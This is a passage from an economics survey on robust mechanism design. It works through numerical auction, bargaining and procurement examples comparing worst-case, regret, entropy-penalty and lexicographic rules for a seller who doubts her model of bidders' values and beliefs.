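The loss arises because agents report only their types, while the useful fact Ana knows is about the town. Whitmeyer shows that if agents may also report the prior, the revelation principle holds again, however the principal weighs the possible priors. The principal still has to count on the agents playing the best equilibrium.

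### Asking the agents what they know

The seller can simply ask Ana and Ben to each report the distribution. If the reports match, she runs Myerson's optimal auction for that distribution, and if they differ, she cancels the sale. Neither bidder gains by being the only one to lie, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. With uniform values, the seller's expected revenue is then 5/12, the same as if she had known the distribution.

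The bidders are also in equilibrium whenever they both tell the same lie. If both report that values are uniform between 0 and 0.02, the seller sets a reserve of 0.01 and her revenue drops to about 1/3. The bidders' combined gain doubles from 1/6 to 1/3, so they have reason to prefer this equilibrium. The cross-check is also brittle, since two honest bidders never get to trade if their estimates differ in the third decimal place.

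More elaborate mechanisms can do better. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline 2026), a review of the field, cites Caillaud and Robert (2005), who show how an uninformed seller can implement the revenue-maximising auction, and Choi and Kim (1999), who do something similar for public goods. In principle, such methods bring an uninformed principal arbitrarily close to what an informed one could achieve. But the mechanisms tend to need several rounds and to ask agents about one another's preferences. Feng and Hartline (2018), in *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design (Prior-independent Auctions for Budgeted Agents)*, think they rely on too literal a reading of equilibrium and would be fragile in practice. Hartline goes further and thinks the theorems count against the model.

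The seller can avoid collusive lies by asking somebody with no stake in the answer. Suppose Carl is a third bidder. The seller picks one of the three at random, say Carl, and bars him from buying. Carl instead sets the reserve price for an auction between the other two and receives 1% of the sale price. Ana and Ben still bid their values, so Carl earns the most by choosing the reserve that maximises revenue.

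Whether Carl's reserve is worth losing a bidder depends on the market. With uniform values, the seller earns 0.41 with his reserve and 0.50 from a plain auction among all three bidders. But she earns almost nothing from a plain auction when one bidder has a very large value K and the rivals' values are close to zero. If the rivals know who the strong bidder is, she earns 0.99K with Carl's reserve unless she happened to bar the strong bidder, so she averages about 0.66K. eBay similarly leaves decisions to an informed party. As Hartline describes it, the platform keeps one set of rules for everything, lets each seller choose an auction or a price, and takes a percentage.

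In *Crowdsourced Bayesian Auctions* (Azar, Chen and Micali, 2012), the seller pays for the information with scoring rules instead of a commission. A scoring rule is a payment that a forecaster expects to be highest if he reports honestly. For example, the seller can ask Carl for the probability r that Ana's value is at least 1/2, then pay him 2r − r² cents if it is and charge him r² cents if it isn't. If Carl thinks the probability is p, he expects 2pr − r² cents, which is largest at r = p. The payments can be tiny, so the main cost is again the loss of a bidder.

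Bidders may know too little to state probabilities. *Mechanism Design with Possibilistic Beliefs* (Chen and Micali, 2015) models a bidder's beliefs as a set of values that rivals might have, and allows the set to be wrong. Suppose Ana's value is 0.2 and she knows only that Ben would pay at least 0.7. A second-price auction would charge Ben 0.2. The seller could instead offer Ana a small share of any price she names for Ben, with a fine if he refuses it. Ana can safely name 0.7, and Ben pays that price.

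The bidders' knowledge can also supplement the seller's own. According to Brooks and Du, Brooks's 2013 paper *Surveying and Selling* considers a seller who knows only certain moments of the distribution of private values, such as an average. A modified second-price auction, in which she also surveys the bidders about their beliefs, has the highest guarantee over all the information structures that fit those moments.

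### How much the seller loses by asking only for types

Whitmeyer's theorem concerns every environment at once, so it leaves open whether the loss matters in ordinary ones. Feng and Hartline proposed a measure, the revelation gap. They suppose that agents know the prior and the principal doesn't. A mechanism's score is the smallest fraction it achieves, over all priors in some family, of what the best mechanism for that prior would achieve. Let ρ_all be the highest score of any mechanism, and ρ_rev the highest score among mechanisms in which agents report only their payoff types and honesty is an equilibrium under every prior. In Hartline's version, the gap is

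1 − ρ_rev / ρ_all.

Hartline gives bounds for three settings.

| Setting | Score when agents report only types | Best score of any mechanism | Revelation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade between one buyer and one seller | 0 | at least 0.5 | 1 |
| Welfare when bidders have equal budgets | 0.37 to 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 to 0.63 |
| Pricing from one past sale | 0.644 to 0.648 | 0.772 to 0.931 | 0.16 to 0.31 |

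In the trading problem, Ben owns a painting that is worth c to him and v to Ana, and the principal wants them to trade whenever v is above c but will not add any money. The principal can toss a coin and let the winner make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The proposer knows the distribution and picks the best offer for it, and no mechanism could give the proposer more on average. Each agent proposes half the time, so together they gain at least half of what they would gain under the best mechanism for that distribution. If v and c are uniform between 0 and 1, the coin toss yields average gains of 1/8, which is eight-ninths of the 9/64 that the best mechanism yields.

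If the principal asks only for v and c, honesty has to be an equilibrium under every prior, including those under which Ana and Ben are certain of each other's numbers, so the ex post conditions must hold. Let ρ be the smallest probability of trade at any pair with v above c, and consider a pair where trade has that probability. Ana could claim a value just above c and still get the painting with probability at least ρ, at a price of about c, so she must get at least ρ(v − c) from being honest. Ben could claim a cost just below v, so he must get at least ρ(v − c) too. But trade at this pair creates only ρ(v − c) in total. Hence ρ is zero, and no such mechanism guarantees any positive fraction of the gains from trade.

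The gap is less dramatic when bidders have budgets. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 1 to spend, and their values for a painting are uniform between 0 and 5.5. The principal, who never pays the bidders, wants the painting to go to whoever values it more. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins and everyone pays their bid. In equilibrium, every bidder with a value above 2 bids the whole budget, so the auction picks at random between two such bidders. The winner's value averages 3.43, against 3.67 without budgets and 2.75 in a lottery. Under a regularity condition, no mechanism does better than this auction, and the bidders work out the right cut-off themselves. The best dominant-strategy auction for this example achieves at most 99% of the same welfare. A known dominant-strategy auction achieves at least 1/e of the optimum, so the true gap could be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.63.

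Feng and Hartline left open whether there is a gap for revenue. Feng, Hartline and Li (2021), in *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples*, found one for a seller who knows a single past customer's value, s, and whose buyer knows the distribution but not s. The seller offers the painting at 0.824s, and the buyer must accept or refuse before learning the price. A buyer with value v accepts if v is at least 0.824 times the average value. For uniform values between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to a price of 0.412, which earns 0.242, or 97% of the optimum. The mechanism also earns 97% for uniform values between 0 and 1,000, because the buyer knows the scale even though the seller does not. For any distribution with a monotone hazard rate, it earns at least 77.2% of the optimum, while a seller who turned s directly into a price could not guarantee more than 64.8%.

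This protection against a wrong prior depends on the buyer's prior being right. If values are uniform between 0 and 1 but Ana thinks they average 1, she accepts only when her own value is above 0.824, and revenue falls to 0.07. If she thinks they average 1/4, the seller earns 0.33, more than the optimal posted price would earn, because Ana agrees to prices that turn out higher than she expected. All three mechanisms that beat truthful reporting rely on agents' beliefs in this way, unlike dominant-strategy mechanisms.

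### When the agents' information is unknown

In the opposite case, the principal knows the relevant distribution but not what the agents have learned. Brooks and Du let preferences depend on a state of the world. The principal knows how likely each state is, and the agents may know the state exactly, have partial information about it, or have none. The agents' beliefs all derive from a common prior that assigns each state the same probability as the principal does.

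A mechanism's guarantee here is the principal's lowest expected payoff across all information structures the agents might have and all equilibria. An information structure's potential is the highest expected payoff that any mechanism can bring the principal, in any equilibrium in which agents are willing to take part. No guarantee can exceed any potential, because for any mechanism and any information structure, the principal's expected payoff in such an equilibrium is at least the mechanism's guarantee and at most the information structure's potential.

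Brooks and Du call a mechanism and an information structure a saddle point if the mechanism's guarantee equals the information structure's potential. No other mechanism can then guarantee the principal more, because no mechanism's guarantee can exceed any information structure's potential. For the same reason, no other information structure has a lower potential, so none is worse for her. The principal also gets the same amount whether she can choose the equilibrium or must plan for the worst one.

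A seller has a painting that is equally likely to be an original worth 1 or a copy worth 0, and Ana is the only buyer. If she knows nothing more, the seller can charge 0.5 and earn the full expected value of 0.5. If she knows the truth, the seller can charge 1 and also earn 0.5 on average. But the seller doesn't know what Ana knows, and each price does badly in some case. At a price of 0.5, for example, Ana might nearly always estimate the value at just under 0.5 and so almost never buy. The fixed price with the highest guaranteed expected revenue is 0.293, and it guarantees only 0.086.

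Suppose the seller draws the price p at random between 0.187 and 1, with density 1/(1.678p). If Ana estimates the value at v, expected revenue is (v − 0.187)/1.678 when v is above 0.187. When v is lower, revenue is zero and the formula is negative, so the formula never overstates revenue. Ana's estimates average 0.5 over everything she might have learned, so expected revenue is at least (0.5 − 0.187)/1.678 = 0.187. No mechanism guarantees more, because if Ana's estimate follows the equal-revenue distribution from 0.187 to 1, every price in that range earns 0.187, which is the potential of that information structure.

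With more bidders, Brooks and Du's solution for such common-value objects is a proportional auction. Each bidder names a number and wins with probability proportional to it, and the total payment depends only on the sum of the numbers. For this painting, the auction guarantees the seller about 0.25 with two bidders, 0.38 with ten and 0.46 with a hundred. As the number of bidders grows, the guarantee approaches the full 0.5, whatever the bidders know. Brooks and Du note that a first-price auction lacks this property.

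### Splitting a surplus when nobody knows the outside option

In his 2026 lecture, Brooks illustrates the theory with a bargaining problem. Ana and Ben can agree on how to split a surplus of 1, as in legal arbitration or peace talks. If they don't, the surplus shrinks to δ, and Ana gets a share θ of it and Ben the rest. The principal wants them to agree, but in this example she doesn't even have a distribution for θ.

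If δ is below 1/2, the principal can guarantee agreement by proposing equal shares. Neither side could get more than δ by refusing, whatever θ is, so both accept regardless of what they know. If δ is above 2/3, the most she can guarantee is the disagreement payoff, δ.

Suppose δ = 0.7, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only Ana knows which. If θ = 1, Ana gets 0.7 without an agreement, so she must be offered at least 0.7 to agree. If θ = 0, she could pretend that θ = 1. An agreement in both cases would therefore leave Ben at most 0.3, less than the 0.35 he gets on average by refusing. The principal can instead offer Ana 0.2 and Ben 0.8, which both accept only when θ = 0, so they agree half the time and the principal's payoff averages 0.85. The principal gets even less under the worst information structures, because both agents have partial information. Each has a signal of how badly they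 need an agreement, and neither knows how strong the other's signal is. Brooks reports that under such information structures, no mechanism can achieve any agreement in any equilibrium when δ is above 2/3.

For δ between 1/2 and 2/3, the best mechanism asks Ana and Ben each to name a number, a for Ana and b for Ben, expressing how much they want an agreement. The probability of agreement, q, depends on the total t = a + b, and Ana's share if they agree is

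((1 − δ)a + δb)/t.

Naming a higher number makes agreement more likely but reduces the agent's share. An agent who names 0 gets a share of δ in any agreement, which is at least what the agent would get by refusing.

In any equilibrium, neither agent gains on average by naming a slightly higher number. So if we add the effects of two such small increases, one by each agent, to the principal's payoff, the average can only go down. The sum is

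δ + (1 − δ)(q + q′) − (2δ − 1)q/t,

where q′ is the rate at which q rises with t. The terms in θ have cancelled, which is why the principal needs no distribution for it. She chooses q so that the sum is the same number at every total until q reaches 1, after which it only rises. That number is then a floor on her payoff, whatever the agents know and whichever equilibrium they play. When δ = 0.6, it is about 0.91, and when δ = 0.65 it is about 0.76.

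### A common prior or free beliefs

Chung and Ely's bidders know their own values and may believe anything about one another, whereas Brooks and Du's agents share a common prior and might not know their own values.

Because these agents might know nothing, they have no payoff types to which the principal could apply the ex post condition. That condition would let her implement only outcomes that ignore private information, so she has to use mechanisms that depend on beliefs.

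The guarantees in these examples depend on the common prior. The painting's seller could guarantee 0.187 because Ana's estimates had to average 0.5. If Ana could hold any belief, she might be sure that the painting was a copy, and no mechanism would guarantee the seller anything. In the bargaining problem without a common prior, Ana might be sure that θ = 1 and Ben that θ = 0. Each would then insist on at least δ, so they could not agree if δ was above 1/2. With δ = 0.6, the principal's guarantee would be 0.6 instead of 0.91.

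Brooks and Du say that whether the common prior is a strength or a weakness depends on how strongly one thinks the world pushes people towards a shared understanding, and on how plausible the worst beliefs are without a common prior. I expect their model to fit bidders who study the same sales records better than it fits two litigants who have each talked only to their own lawyer.

### Brooks and Du's case against their own approach

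Brooks and Du call their article a case for and against the worst case. Their most basic worry is that the worst case may not matter. Suppose one mechanism always gives the principal a payoff of 1, and another gives 2 except in a single equilibrium of a single information structure, where it gives 0. The worst-case criterion ranks the first higher. Brooks and Du therefore treat a high guarantee as a reason to look at a mechanism, not as proof that it is good, and they advise checking whether the information it guards against is plausible.

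The principal can narrow the range of information the agents might have. Brooks, Du and Haberman have worked out how to put an upper limit on what agents know. A lower limit is harder, but it matters because people often know their own tastes. The theory does not yet justify the model of independent private values, which Brooks and Du regard as the field's most successful.

Their second worry is participation. Brooks and Du require that each agent have a secure action, one that never leaves them worse off than staying out. Suppose two neighbours could build a fence that costs 1 and is almost certainly worth 0.8 to each. A neighbour who takes the secure action pays nothing, and the other would not pay 1 alone, so it is an equilibrium for both to hold back, and the guarantee is zero. Yet whatever the neighbours know, some mechanism has an equilibrium in which they split the cost and gain almost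 0.6 between them. The best guarantee is therefore well below the lowest potential, and there is no saddle point. Brooks's lecture adds a later result, that requiring a secure action does not lower the guarantee if the principal already insists that agents be willing to take part in every equilibrium under every information structure. The fence example is therefore an argument against that participation requirement.

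The mechanisms may also be hard to run. A proportional auction for a single painting is a lottery with carefully calculated odds, and bidders have to trust the seller to conduct it fairly. Dividing shares of a company the same way would be easier.

Brooks and Du's deepest doubt is about how agents would behave. They prove that a principal can always get as close as she likes to the best guarantee with a mechanism whose actions are ordered, where the deviation that matters is one step further from the secure action. This makes the mathematics tractable, but they concede that it keeps things simple only for the analyst, and real bidders may have no idea what number to name. In his lecture, Brooks lists as a drawback of the approach that it lacks an intuitive language for communicating with the mechanism. The guarantee covers every equilibrium, but Brooks and Du admit that they cannot say when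 people in a complicated mechanism would reach one.

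## Weighing the two doubts

A seller is usually unsure of bidders' preferences and of their beliefs about one another, and an auction that protects her against errors about one can expose her to errors about the other. She has to decide which errors to guard against, and how much.

### Three auctions in three situations

In the example with two bidders whose values are each 10 or 100, the seller is choosing between Myerson's side-bet auction, a second-price auction with a reserve of 100, and a second-price auction with no reserve. In her model, both values are low with probability 1/3, both are high with probability 1/3, and one is low and the other high with probability 1/3.

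The seller worries about two errors. Bidders with high values may think a rival with a low value is slightly more likely than she assumes, in which case they all report 10 in the side-bet auction. Or high values may be much rarer than she thinks, with both values low 90% of the time, one high 5% and both high 5%. Average revenue is then as follows.

| | Side bets | Reserve of 100 | Plain auction |
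|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right | 70 | 66.67 | 40 |
| High bidders' beliefs are wrong | −20 | 66.67 | 40 |
| Values are mostly low | −6.50 | 10 | 14.50 |

In the last row, the seller loses 20 in nine out of ten side-bet auctions, and the rare sales at 130 and 100 do not make up for these losses. The row is based on bidders behaving as before, which they would do even if they knew the new frequencies. A high bidder still meets a low rival one time in three (the probability is 0.025 for a low rival and 0.05 for a high one), so bidding honestly is still just worthwhile. A low bidder now meets another low bidder 97% of the time, and so is very willing to take the bet.

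No auction is best in every row, so the seller's choice depends on whether she can attach probabilities to the rows and, if she can't, on how she decides without them.

### Probabilities for the models themselves

The standard approach is to give each model a probability and maximise expected revenue. If the seller worries only about beliefs, side bets earn 3.33 more than the reserve when she is right and 86.67 less when she is wrong, so a 3.7% chance of being wrong is enough to reject them. If she worries only that values are mostly low, the break-even chance is about 17%.

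The seller needs far more doubt to justify giup the reserve for the plain auction. The reserve earns 26.67 more than the plain auction in the first two rows and only 4.50 less in the last, so she should drop it only if the probability that values are mostly low is above about 86%. Her doubts about beliefs don't affect this comparison, because neither auction depends on what bidders believe about one another.

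The 3.7% is particular to this example, and the same calculation gives very different answers for other side-bet auctions. The last row of the table uses an example from Carroll's survey. Two bidders' values are uniform between 0 and 1, equal half the time and independent otherwise. Each bidder pays the seller 1 if the reports differ and receives 1 if they match. The error in this case is that bidders have found out whether their values are equal or independent.

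| Example | Side bets, model right | Side bets, beliefs wrong | Auction without bets | Break-even chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values 10 and 100, rival alike with probability 51% | 77.05 | about −1,070 | 74.50 | 0.2% |
| Values 10 and 100, rival alike with probability 2/3 | 70 | −20 | 66.67 | 3.7% |
| Values 50 and 100, rival alike with probability 2/3 | 83.33 | 33.33 | 75 | 17% |
| Carroll's example, against a reserve of 1/2 | 0.58 | −0.75 | 0.40 | 14% |

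Myerson's bets leave no margin for error. A seller might accept a 3.7% chance of error, but the chance is nearer a half if high bidders are as likely to overestimate the chance of a low rival as to underestimate it. The serious candidate is therefore the auction with larger bets, which tolerates some error. The version that tolerates an error of 0.03 earns 68.21 if beliefs stay in range and loses 33.5 per sale if high bidders' beliefs fall outside it and they lie. It beats the reserve as long as the chance of that loss is below 1.5%.

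The standard objection is that the seller has no basis for these probabilities. She may have no idea whether the chance that high bidders are mistaken is 1% or 30%. One reply is that she rarely needs the exact number, only which side of a threshold it falls on, and if she can't rule out 30%, she can already decide about side bets. A deeper reply comes from Leonard Savage, who in 1954 set out axioms of consistent choice and proved that anyone who satisfies them behaves as if maximising an expected value under a single probability distribution. One of these axioms, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options give the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. Brooks notes in his lecture that a principal who declines to have a prior gives up Savage's axioms, and this one in particular.

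### A set of probabilities instead of one

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) worked out which axioms a maxmin decision maker satisfies instead. They kept the requirements that preferences be complete, transitive, continuous and monotone, but weakened the independence axiom. Under the full axiom, if the seller prefers option A to option B, she must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C, whatever C is. They required this only when C is a sure amount. They also added uncertainty aversion, which means that if she is indifferent between two options, she likes a coin toss between them at least as much as either.

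Suppose one auction earns 100 if values are high and nothing if they are low, and another does the reverse. Neither guarantees any revenue, but a coin toss between them earns 50 on average whether values are high or low. A maxmin seller therefore values the toss at 50, while an expected-value seller who is indifferent between the auctions gains nothing from tossing.

By the theorem, a person who satisfies these axioms acts as if she ranked each option by its lowest expected value over a set of distributions. Her choices uniquely determine that set, provided it is convex. A seller who uses maxmin therefore need not consider every conceivable situation possible. If she does consider every mixture of the three rows possible, including certainty that values are mostly low, she picks the plain auction, which never earns less than 14.50. If instead she thinks that the chance of wrong beliefs is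 at most 10% and the chance of mostly low values is at most 20%, side bets guarantee 45.7, the reserve 55.3 and the plain auction 34.9, so she picks the reserve. She picks the plain auction only if she considers it possible that the chance of mostly low values is above 86%, the same threshold an expected-value seller uses.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two ways a choice can be rational for a person with such a set. A choice is objectively rational if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's under every distribution in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the alternative's. With the smaller set above, preferring the reserve to the plain auction is objectively rational, because the plain auction does not have a higher expected value under any distribution in the set. Preferring the reserve to side bets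 is only subjectively rational, because the set includes the view of a seller who is certain of her model, and she would prefer the side bets. On this reading, maxmin is a way to rank options that the evidence leaves unranked. Before applying it, the seller can check whether one option does at least as well as the other under every distribution she takes seriously.

The axioms take the seller's set as given and do not determine which set she should have. A maxmin seller also considers only the worst case. Suppose a fire might break out during the sale and cost her 50 whichever auction she runs, and she cannot rule out that it is certain. All three auctions now guarantee −50, so the rule gives her no reason to prefer one, even though the fire has nothing to do with the choice. This violates the sure-thing principle. Brooks, who has built much of his work on maxmin, admits that economists have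 yet to find a convincing justification for it, though he thinks the approach has been productive.

### Regret and shares of the best

The fire does not affect the choice of a seller who minimises regret, because she compares each auction with the best one for the same situation and the 50 cancels out. The competitive ratio also compares a mechanism with a benchmark, but it divides instead of subtracting, and ranks mechanisms by the lowest share of the benchmark they achieve in any situation. Both rules need a list of situations and a benchmark, but no probabilities. The table uses two benchmarks, the best of the three auctions in each row and the full surplus, which is 70 in the first two rows and 19 when values are mostly low.

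| | Side bets | Reserve of 100 | Plain auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest revenue | −20 | 10 | **14.50** |
| Largest regret, against the best of the three | 86.67 | **4.50** | 30 |
| Largest regret, against the full surplus | 90 | **9** | 30 |
| Lowest share of the best of the three | negative | **69%** | 57% |
| Lowest share of the full surplus | negative | 53% | **57%** |

The reserve does much better than the plain auction on regret, with either benchmark. Its largest regret is in the row with little money at stake, while the plain auction gives up 30 in the row where a lot is at stake. Regret keeps a poor market, in which every auction earns little, from determining the choice. This is also why Bergemann and Schlag could use regret to set a price where maxmin gave no guidance.

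The bottom two rows show the main objection. The share-based rule picks the reserve when the benchmark is the best of the three auctions and the plain auction when the benchmark is the full surplus, although the seller's options and their revenues are the same in both rows. She could switch from one benchmark to the other by learning of a fourth auction that does well when values are mostly low, even if she would never use it. Choice by regret can flip in the same way. Expected value and maxmin avoid this problem because they score each option on its own. The usual reply is to fix in advance a benchmark that does not depend on the menu, such as the full surplus. That removes the inconsistency but does not explain why the seller should care about falling short of a surplus she cannot attain.

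Ratios have an advantage when the seller doesn't know the scale of the problem. Pavan describes a result of this kind by Bergemann, Heumann and Morris for a buyer who knows what a good is worth to her but nothing about the supplier's costs. Suppose q units are worth 2√q to her and cost the supplier k each. She offers to pay half of what the goods are worth, or √q. The supplier then produces 1/(4k²) units, and the buyer keeps 1/(2k). The largest possible surplus is 1/k, so she gets half of it, whatever k is. No payment rule guarantees a larger share. In their model the best guarantee ranges from the whole surplus down to a fraction 1/e as demand becomes more elastic. The drawback of using ratios is that a 50% shortfall counts the same in a tiny market as in a huge one.

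### A penalty for distance from the best guess

Maxmin over a set treats every distribution inside it alike and ignores every distribution outside. A seller with a good but imperfect model may want something more gradual. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, bring ideas from robust control theory, which engineers use to steer systems they have only approximately modelled, into statistical decision theory. In the best-known rule from this approach, the decision maker has one reference distribution q and imagines an opponent who may replace it with any other distribution p, but who pays for the distance between them. The score of a mechanism is

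the minimum over p of [ average revenue under p + c·Σ p·ln(p/q) ],

where the sum, called relative entropy, is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. The number c is how much revenue a unit of distance costs the opponent. The minimum works out to

−c·ln( Σ q·e^(−revenue/c) ).

When c is very large, the opponent does not move, and the score is the ordinary average under q. As c shrinks towards zero, the score falls to the worst outcome that q allows.

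In the 10/100 auction, a seller whose reference distribution puts probability 1/3 on each of the three pairs of values chooses side bets if c is above about 308, the reserve if c is between about 14 and 308, and the plain auction if c is below about 14. At c = 100, she evaluates the reserve as if both bidders had the low value 58% of the time instead of 33%. The mostly low distribution is at a distance of 0.70 from her reference, which is too far to affect her score.

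She has protected herself only against errors in the distribution of values, because she still assumes that bidders report honestly. A seller with c = 1,000 would therefore run the side-bet auction and then lose 20 on every sale if high bidders' beliefs were slightly off. A penalty on distance has to cover the agents' beliefs as well, but distance between beliefs is harder to define. Pham and Yamashita showed that nearly identical priors can produce very different beliefs.

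In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020), Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci extend the idea to a decision maker who has several models and suspects that none is right. The penalty on the opponent's choice now depends on its distance from the nearest model on her list. If the penalty rules out any choice off the list, the rule becomes Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin over the list, and if the list has one model, it becomes the penalty rule above. The same criterion therefore covers both not knowing which model is right and knowing that all of them are simplifications.

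The objection to both rules is that somebody has to choose c. In slides on climate economics, Hansen (2026) argues that policymakers cannot avoid deciding how much weight to give best guesses and how much to give potentially bad outcomes. If the seller in the 10/100 auction runs the side-bet auction with probability x and otherwise sets the reserve, her expected revenue under her model rises by 3.33x and her worst-case revenue over beliefs falls by 86.67x. She therefore gives up 26 units of guaranteed revenue for each extra unit of expected revenue.

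### When several mechanisms share the best guarantee

Maxmin often leaves a large number of mechanisms tied. Researchers have proposed three ways to choose among them.

The least controversial approach is to discard dominated mechanisms, which are never better than some other mechanism and sometimes worse. This test grew out of Börgers's objection to Chung and Ely. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) studies a principal who does not know how capable agents are. In its model, the undominated mechanisms are exactly those that are optimal under some prior distribution, so the principal must still choose among them.

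The plain auction drops out of the comparison above because another auction earns more in every row and still makes honesty a dominant strategy. With values of 10 and 100, a high bidder who meets a low one pays 10 in the plain auction but would be willing to pay 55. Claiming to be low would win the object only half the time, for an expected gain of 45, and paying 55 leaves the same gain. An auction that charges a lone high bidder 55, and otherwise works like the plain one, earns 55 if the model is right, 55 if high bidders' beliefs are wrong and 16.75 if values are mostly low. The seller should now drop the reserve once the chance of mostly low values passes 63%, rather than 86%, because part of the revenue that caution seemed to sacrifice was lost only through the plain auction's poor design.

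Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, goes further by giving the principal an ordered list of beliefs. The principal ranks mechanisms by their expected payoff under the first belief and uses each later belief only to break ties left by the earlier ones. If the first belief puts weight only on the worst cases for the chosen mechanism, the result is ordinary maxmin. If every case also gets weight under some belief on the list, the chosen mechanism is undominated as well. The strictest version, proper robustness, requires cases that are worse for the principal to come earlier. The principal then makes the worst case as good as possible, then the second worst, and so on.

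Suppose a seller makes a product of quality q at a cost of q²/2, and a buyer values it at q or 2q. The maxmin criterion requires the seller to offer the low buyer quality 1 at a price of 1, for a profit of 0.50. It allows any quality from 1 to 3 for the high buyer, because each can be priced to earn at least 0.50. Refinement leaves only quality 2, the efficient level, at a price of 3, for a profit of 1. With more than two types, an undominated maxmin mechanism can give buyers in the middle too little quality, but proper robustness rules this out. In auctions, proper robustness also selects efficient mechanisms, including the one that charges a lone high bidder 55.

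This overturns the main lesson of Myerson's theory, in which a seller withholds the object from low bidders to collect more from high ones. Kambhampati explains that the ordered beliefs are the limit of ordinary priors under which low values are overwhelmingly more likely than high ones. A seller with such a prior expects almost no high bidders from whom to collect the extra revenue. That makes the efficient result less surprising and also shows how extreme the caution is.

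Caution does not always lead to efficiency either. In Kambhampati's model of a public good, a firm can build something that each resident values at either 1 or 0, at a cost of 0.50 per resident, and residents can decline to pay. If two of three residents want it, building it is worth 2 and costs 1.50, but the properly robust mechanism builds it only 43% of the time. With 100 residents of whom 90 want it, the probability is below 0.1%. When nearly everybody wants the good, each resident can expect it to be built even if they decline to pay, so the firm can collect little from anyone. Building is therefore riskiest for the firm when many residents want the good, and it protects itself by rarely building in those cases.

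In *Robust Procurement*, Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2025) have the principal shortlist the mechanisms with the highest guarantee, then pick the one with the highest expected payoff under her best-guess model. They have in mind an expert who designs a contract and needs approval from a sceptical authority. Oil and gas contracts, for instance, have to stay viable under conservative price assumptions. The same two steps also describe a principal who does not fully trust her own model.

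They study a buyer who faces one supplier with a privately known unit cost k. In a numerical version, q units are worth 4q − q²/2 to the buyer, whose best guess is that k is uniform between 1 and 2. David Baron and Myerson solved the expected-value problem in 1982. In their solution, the buyer treats the virtual cost, k + F(k)/f(k), as the unit cost and buys until another unit is worth no more than that. Here the virtual cost is 2k − 1, so she buys 5 − 2k units. This is less than the efficient 4 − k unless k = 1, because larger orders from a high-cost supplier would give a low-cost one more reason to exaggerate its cost.

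If the supplier's cost is certain to be 2, that restraint is pointless because there are no lower-cost suppliers to discourage, and the buyer gets 1 unit when she should have bought 2. The cautious contract therefore adds a quantity floor, which requires every supplier to deliver at least the efficient quantity for the highest cost, 2 units in this case.

| Contract | Units bought at cost k | Expected payoff under best guess | Guarantee |
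|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess alone | 5 − 2k | 2.17 | 1.50 |
| Best guess with a quantity floor | 5 − 2k, but at least 2 | 2.08 | 2.00 |
| Fixed order, 2 units for 4 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Mishra and colleagues prove that the contract with the floor is always the best choice when the doubt is only about the distribution of costs. The buyer's best guess still matters, because under this contract she buys from low-cost suppliers exactly as she would without any doubts. The floor lowers her expected payoff by 4% here and raises her guarantee by a third. When she is also unsure how much the good is worth, she may have to buy less from suppliers with middling costs to guard against overestimating demand.

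Kambhampati's rule would select a different contract, one that buys the efficient 4 − k units. If costs come in steps of 0.1, this contract earns the buyer between 2 and 2.05, while the contract with the floor earns up to 2.30 from the cheapest supplier. The efficient contract is still better under ordered beliefs because it earns 0.005 more when the cost is 1.9, the second-worst case, and no gain at lower costs can outweigh that.

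The two-step rule has a milder form of the same fault, because even the smallest improvement in the guarantee outweighs any loss in expected payoff. Mishra and colleagues therefore also consider a longer shortlist of every mechanism whose guarantee is at least a given fraction of the best one. If the authority in the numerical example accepted 75% of the best guarantee, it would approve the best-guess contract without any floor. Choosing that fraction is the same kind of judgement as choosing c.

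The choice of rule can also decide which instrument a regulator uses. Mishra and colleagues compare regulating a monopolist's price with regulating its quantity. Under the expected-value approach, price regulation is better because quantity can adjust to demand. Under maxmin, the two do equally well. Under the two-step rule, quantity regulation is better if the markups the regulator would allow under the best guess are large, and price regulation is better if uncertainty about demand is large.

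### Averaging over values and guarding against beliefs

The seller can use a different rule for each doubt. Chung and Ely's seller averages over values, because she has learned their distribution from data on similar auctions, and takes the worst case over beliefs, which are "arguably never observed". In the 10/100 auction this leads to the reserve. Brooks and Du argue more generally that a theory meant for use should require only quantities that its users could specify, from data or by introspection, and that the worst case is a way of "solving out" the others. They add that if the principal's prior is wrong, the lower bound on their mechanisms' guarantee falls only in proportion to the error, so averaging over fundamentals is not reckless.

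In the 10/100 auction, comparing the possible gains and losses may give a better argument than the one from data. Guarding against errors in beliefs means giving up side bets, which costs the seller 3.33 if the model is right and saves 86.67 if high bidders lie. Guarding against errors in values means giving up the reserve for the plain auction, which costs 26.67 if the model is right and saves 4.50 if values are mostly low. A seller who maximizes expected revenue and has moderate doubts of both kinds would therefore insure against errors in beliefs but not errors in values, even if she thought beliefs were no harder to observe.

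Other examples reverse these costs. A seller who believes that two bidders' values are uniform between 0 and 1 gives up 1/12 in expected revenue by dropping the reserve price of 1/2, but gains 1/6 if values in fact only run up to 1/2. A one-in-three chance of that lower range is enough to justify dropping the reserve. In Carroll's example, giving up side bets costs about a third of revenue. The mixed rule therefore fits markets where beliefs add little revenue and the seller has seen many sales, but it doesn't hold in general.

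The claim that nobody observes beliefs is also too strong. In a first-price auction, Ana's best bid z satisfies

v − z = G(z)/g(z),

where v is her value, G(z) is the probability she gives to Ben's bid being below z, and g is its density. If the seller knows from elsewhere that Ana's value is 0.6 and sees her bid 0.4, the left side is 0.2. Had Ana expected Ben's bids to be uniform between 0 and 1/2, the right side would be 0.4 at that bid, and she would have bid less. So the bid reveals that she expects tougher competition.

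To draw that inference, the seller has to know Ana's value separately, for instance from second-price auctions in which the same people bid, because a single set of first-price bids cannot reveal both values and beliefs. The seller can instead assume equilibrium with correct beliefs, so that G is the observed distribution of bids, but this assumes away the error she was worried about. Ana must also be risk-neutral and good at choosing bids. Even then, each bid reveals the ratio G/g at only one point, and only for Ben's bids, not his values.

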